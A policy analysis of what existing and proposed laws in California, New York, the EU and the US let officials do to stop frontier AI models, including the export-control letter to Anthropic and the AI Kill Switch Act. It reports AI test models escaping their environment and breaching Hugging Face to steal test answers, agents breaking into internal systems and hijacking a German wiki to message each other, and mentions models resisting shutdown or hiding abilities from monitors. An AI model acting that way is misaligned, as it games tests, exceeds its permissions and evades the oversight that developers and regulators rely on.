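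Nothing in SB 53 lets an official refuse, delay or end a training run or a release. A developer has to publish a report when it releases a new model, but it doesn't need approval. The amended RAISE Act gives officials no such power either. Under older consumer law, California's attorney general can ask a court to stop unlawful business practices, but a company that follows its framework and files its reports has not violated SB 53.

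### The European power to withdraw a model

The European Commission has a standing power to take a frontier model off the market. Its AI Office can demand documents from the developer and run its own evaluation of the model. It can then open a dialogue in which the developer may offer commitments. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal ends further supply, while a recall also covers copies that customers already have.

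The Act uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. Oddly, the Commission needs an evaluation that raises serious concern before it can ask for measures to reduce a risk, but it can ask for a withdrawal wherever that is "necessary and appropriate". EU courts would still expect the Commission to show that a milder step would not have worked.

The power covers only the EU market. The Commission may hear about a large American training run while it is under way, but it cannot order the company to stop. A developer could withdraw a model from Europe, keep selling it elsewhere, and use it in-house to build the next one. Losing European customers would be expensive, so the threat might still persuade a company to fix a specific fault, though probably not a company that expected to reach superintelligence first.

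Withdrawal also works badly once a developer has published a model's weights, because people can keep running the copies they downloaded. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* cites Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled in July 2026. It also reports that the AI Office had struggled to access some closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

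### Chip controls and the comparison

American export controls can forbid more than the state laws can, but they apply only to chips going abroad. Officials learn from licence applications which foreign buyers want advanced chips, and how many. A developer that buys the same chips for a data centre in Texas needs no licence and does not have to report the purchase to the export-control office. The controls can therefore slow a Chinese project while American ones continue.

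| Surviving rule | What officials can know | What they can demand | What they can forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, some accidents, summaries of risks from internal use | That a large developer follow its own framework | False statements about catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety frameworks, and accidents within 72 hours | Much the same as California | Much the same as California |
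| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Models above 10^25 FLOP, serious incidents, the results of official evaluations | Testing, risk reduction and security | Supply of a model in the EU |
| US chip controls | Who abroad is seeking licences for advanced chips | A licence for controlled exports | Exports, including some chips made abroad with US technology |

None of these rules would let an official end a training run in the United States, where most frontier developers work.

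### The July 2026 incident

In mid-July 2026 an AI system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face announced the intrusion but did not know whose model was behind it. On 21 July OpenAI said that two models it was testing, one of them unreleased, had escaped their test environment and carried out the breach, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. The models were trying to cheat on a test by stealing the answers. No one is known to have been hurt.

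Until OpenAI identified the models, an official with the power to stop them would not have known which company to call. Reporting duties are meant to give officials this information, but SB 53 probably did not require a report. Its rule on loss of control applies only when someone is hurt, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes.

California could have relied instead on the part of SB 53 about models that deceive their developers. OpenAI's agents had also breached the company's own internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI could answer that breaking into a system is not deception, or that the law excludes behaviour a test was designed to bring out. Even if California won that argument, the company would have had 15 days to report.

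The RAISE Act did not apply yet. Since Trump had revoked Biden's order, no federal AI law required OpenAI to tell Washington.

The EU had the strongest claim to a report. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that Article 55 of the Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice, which OpenAI signed, allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Act mostly governs models on the market, so it may not have covered this case. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed a similar incident, had each informed the Commission before going public. Both statements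 can be true, since the companies had no duty to tell Parliament.

OpenAI later filed a formal EU report about a different incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to message one another. The incident happened in the spring, and the Commission would not say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the company reported it promptly.

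California had no power to stop the models. The Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers, and even those would not have let it shut down a test inside an American company. The US Commerce Department might have tried export law, but OpenAI was the only organisation that could clearly have stopped the models in time. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said that their own models had also hacked real systems during tests before release.

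### The export-control letter to Anthropic

A month before the Hugging Face attack, the Commerce Department took two American models off the market in a day. Officials were alarmed when another company said it had got past the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities. They tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and failed, an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

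On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or a related model, Fable 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic thought the reported weaknesses were minor and common to other models, but it switched both models off for everyone because it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice.

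The department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department often sends such letters to stop particular sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but finds no precedent for one this broad.

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

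Both grounds have weak points. The department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had told companies that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The military-intelligence regulation names particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control office, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global (2026)). A judge might disagree that no review was needed, because the section on emerging technologies sets up an interagency process for identifying them.

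An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The weaknesses made little difference at first, however, because Anthropic complied the same day. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). By mid-July S&P Global was describing the controls as temporary.

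This is the best evidence in the record for people who want to base a halt on existing law. An administration that disliked AI regulation found a 2018 statute and used it within days, without a new agency or a vote in Congress. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement for new models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's actions since April nonetheless amount to licensing in practice.

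Yet the letter did not forbid Anthropic to train models. A company able to check its customers' citizenship could have kept selling to Americans and building its next model. The ban on foreign employees came closer to limiting development, because AI companies rely heavily on researchers from abroad. A government could use such a ban to slow a project but not to halt it, since American researchers could continue the work.

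An emergency power that depends on one official's letters is also easy to misuse or abandon. The government did not publish the first letter or explain why it had singled out Anthropic. The Department of War had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security notes that some observers suspected Anthropic was a target. Tech Policy Press calls export controls a "blunt tool". The controls also alarmed other countries that depend on American AI, and a halt would need those countries' cooperation. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked US diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch".

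### Bills that would add a stopping power

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical means to shut down their models, and it would let the homeland security secretary order them to do so. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model built with more than $100 million worth of computing power.

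The secretary could act after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include a model interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its abilities from a monitor, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage also counts. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, twenty times the most that California can seek for a violation of SB 53.

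The bill might not have covered the incident that Lieu cited to promote it. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was testing its models when they escaped. The government could argue that this was not red-teaming, which the bill defines as taking place in a controlled environment, because Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that the incident fell under that term instead. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, which may explain the exception. Congress could narrow the exception by adding that a test ends when a model reaches a system outside it.

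The Kill Switch Act would also be of limited use in a halt. The actions it lists, such as cutting off users and shutting a model down, apply to existing models, and the company would have to preserve the weights. The secretary could not act just because a planned training run looked dangerous. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says the bill, as written, would not affect open-weight models.

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act might allow earlier action. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November 2026. It combines safety frameworks and accident reports with emergency authority to stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). On that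 wording, officials would not have to wait for an incident. The outline would also let states pass stricter laws. The sponsors have not published a bill, so it is unclear who could order a halt, how long it would last and whether it could cover training.

Senators have been drafting a bill that would create a similar power. It would also put a duty of care on AI companies but override state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Anthropic, itself an AI developer, has proposed a bill that would let the Commerce Department stop a model, but only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would allow orders to fix or pause a model. The federal proposal closest to a halt is the Sanders–Casar ban, which would stop work above a compute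 threshold without requiring evidence that a particular model is dangerous.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* raises a practical objection to emergency powers. A legislature can easily authorise a shutdown, but officials also need to know what evidence justifies one, and someone must have tested the procedure beforehand. The attack in July supports this objection, because Hugging Face could see it but could not tell whose model was carrying it out.

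### Whether weak laws lead to stronger ones

The surviving laws may well have survived because they are weak. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which included a shutdown duty, and Hochul insisted on removing the RAISE Act's ban on dangerous releases. Before SB 53 passed, lawmakers cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a California Legislature analysis. If companies and governors tolerate these laws because they stop nothing, their survival is little evidence of how long a law that could stop AI development would last.

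Supporters of reporting laws reply that these laws produce the evidence for stronger ones. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma in which lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. They think SB 53 eases this dilemma by making companies disclose what they know, and they call the law "a critical first step". *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, also argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

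California's record gives the reply some support. On 18 November 2026, about two years after Newsom vetoed the shutdown duty, the state released recommendations that include mandatory safety standards and an emergency shutdown power. They are not law yet, but they suggest that a government can start with a weak law and seek a stronger one later.

SB 53's reports probably deserve little of the credit, though. The evidence that alarmed politicians in 2026 came largely from a company that had been hacked and from AI companies' own announcements. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute cited the summer's incidents in a letter to the Senate and warned that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

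The reply would be stronger if the laws covered near misses as well as injuries, as Trahan's revised bill would. That change would cost companies little, and regulators would learn about failures that companies might prefer to keep quiet. It would not guarantee that stronger laws pass in time. The Kill Switch Act was introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but Congress has not passed it, and it will lapse in early January.

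From 2027, California's emergency office must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the critical safety incidents that developers report to it. Under the present definition of such incidents, the summary could leave out an escape like the one in July.
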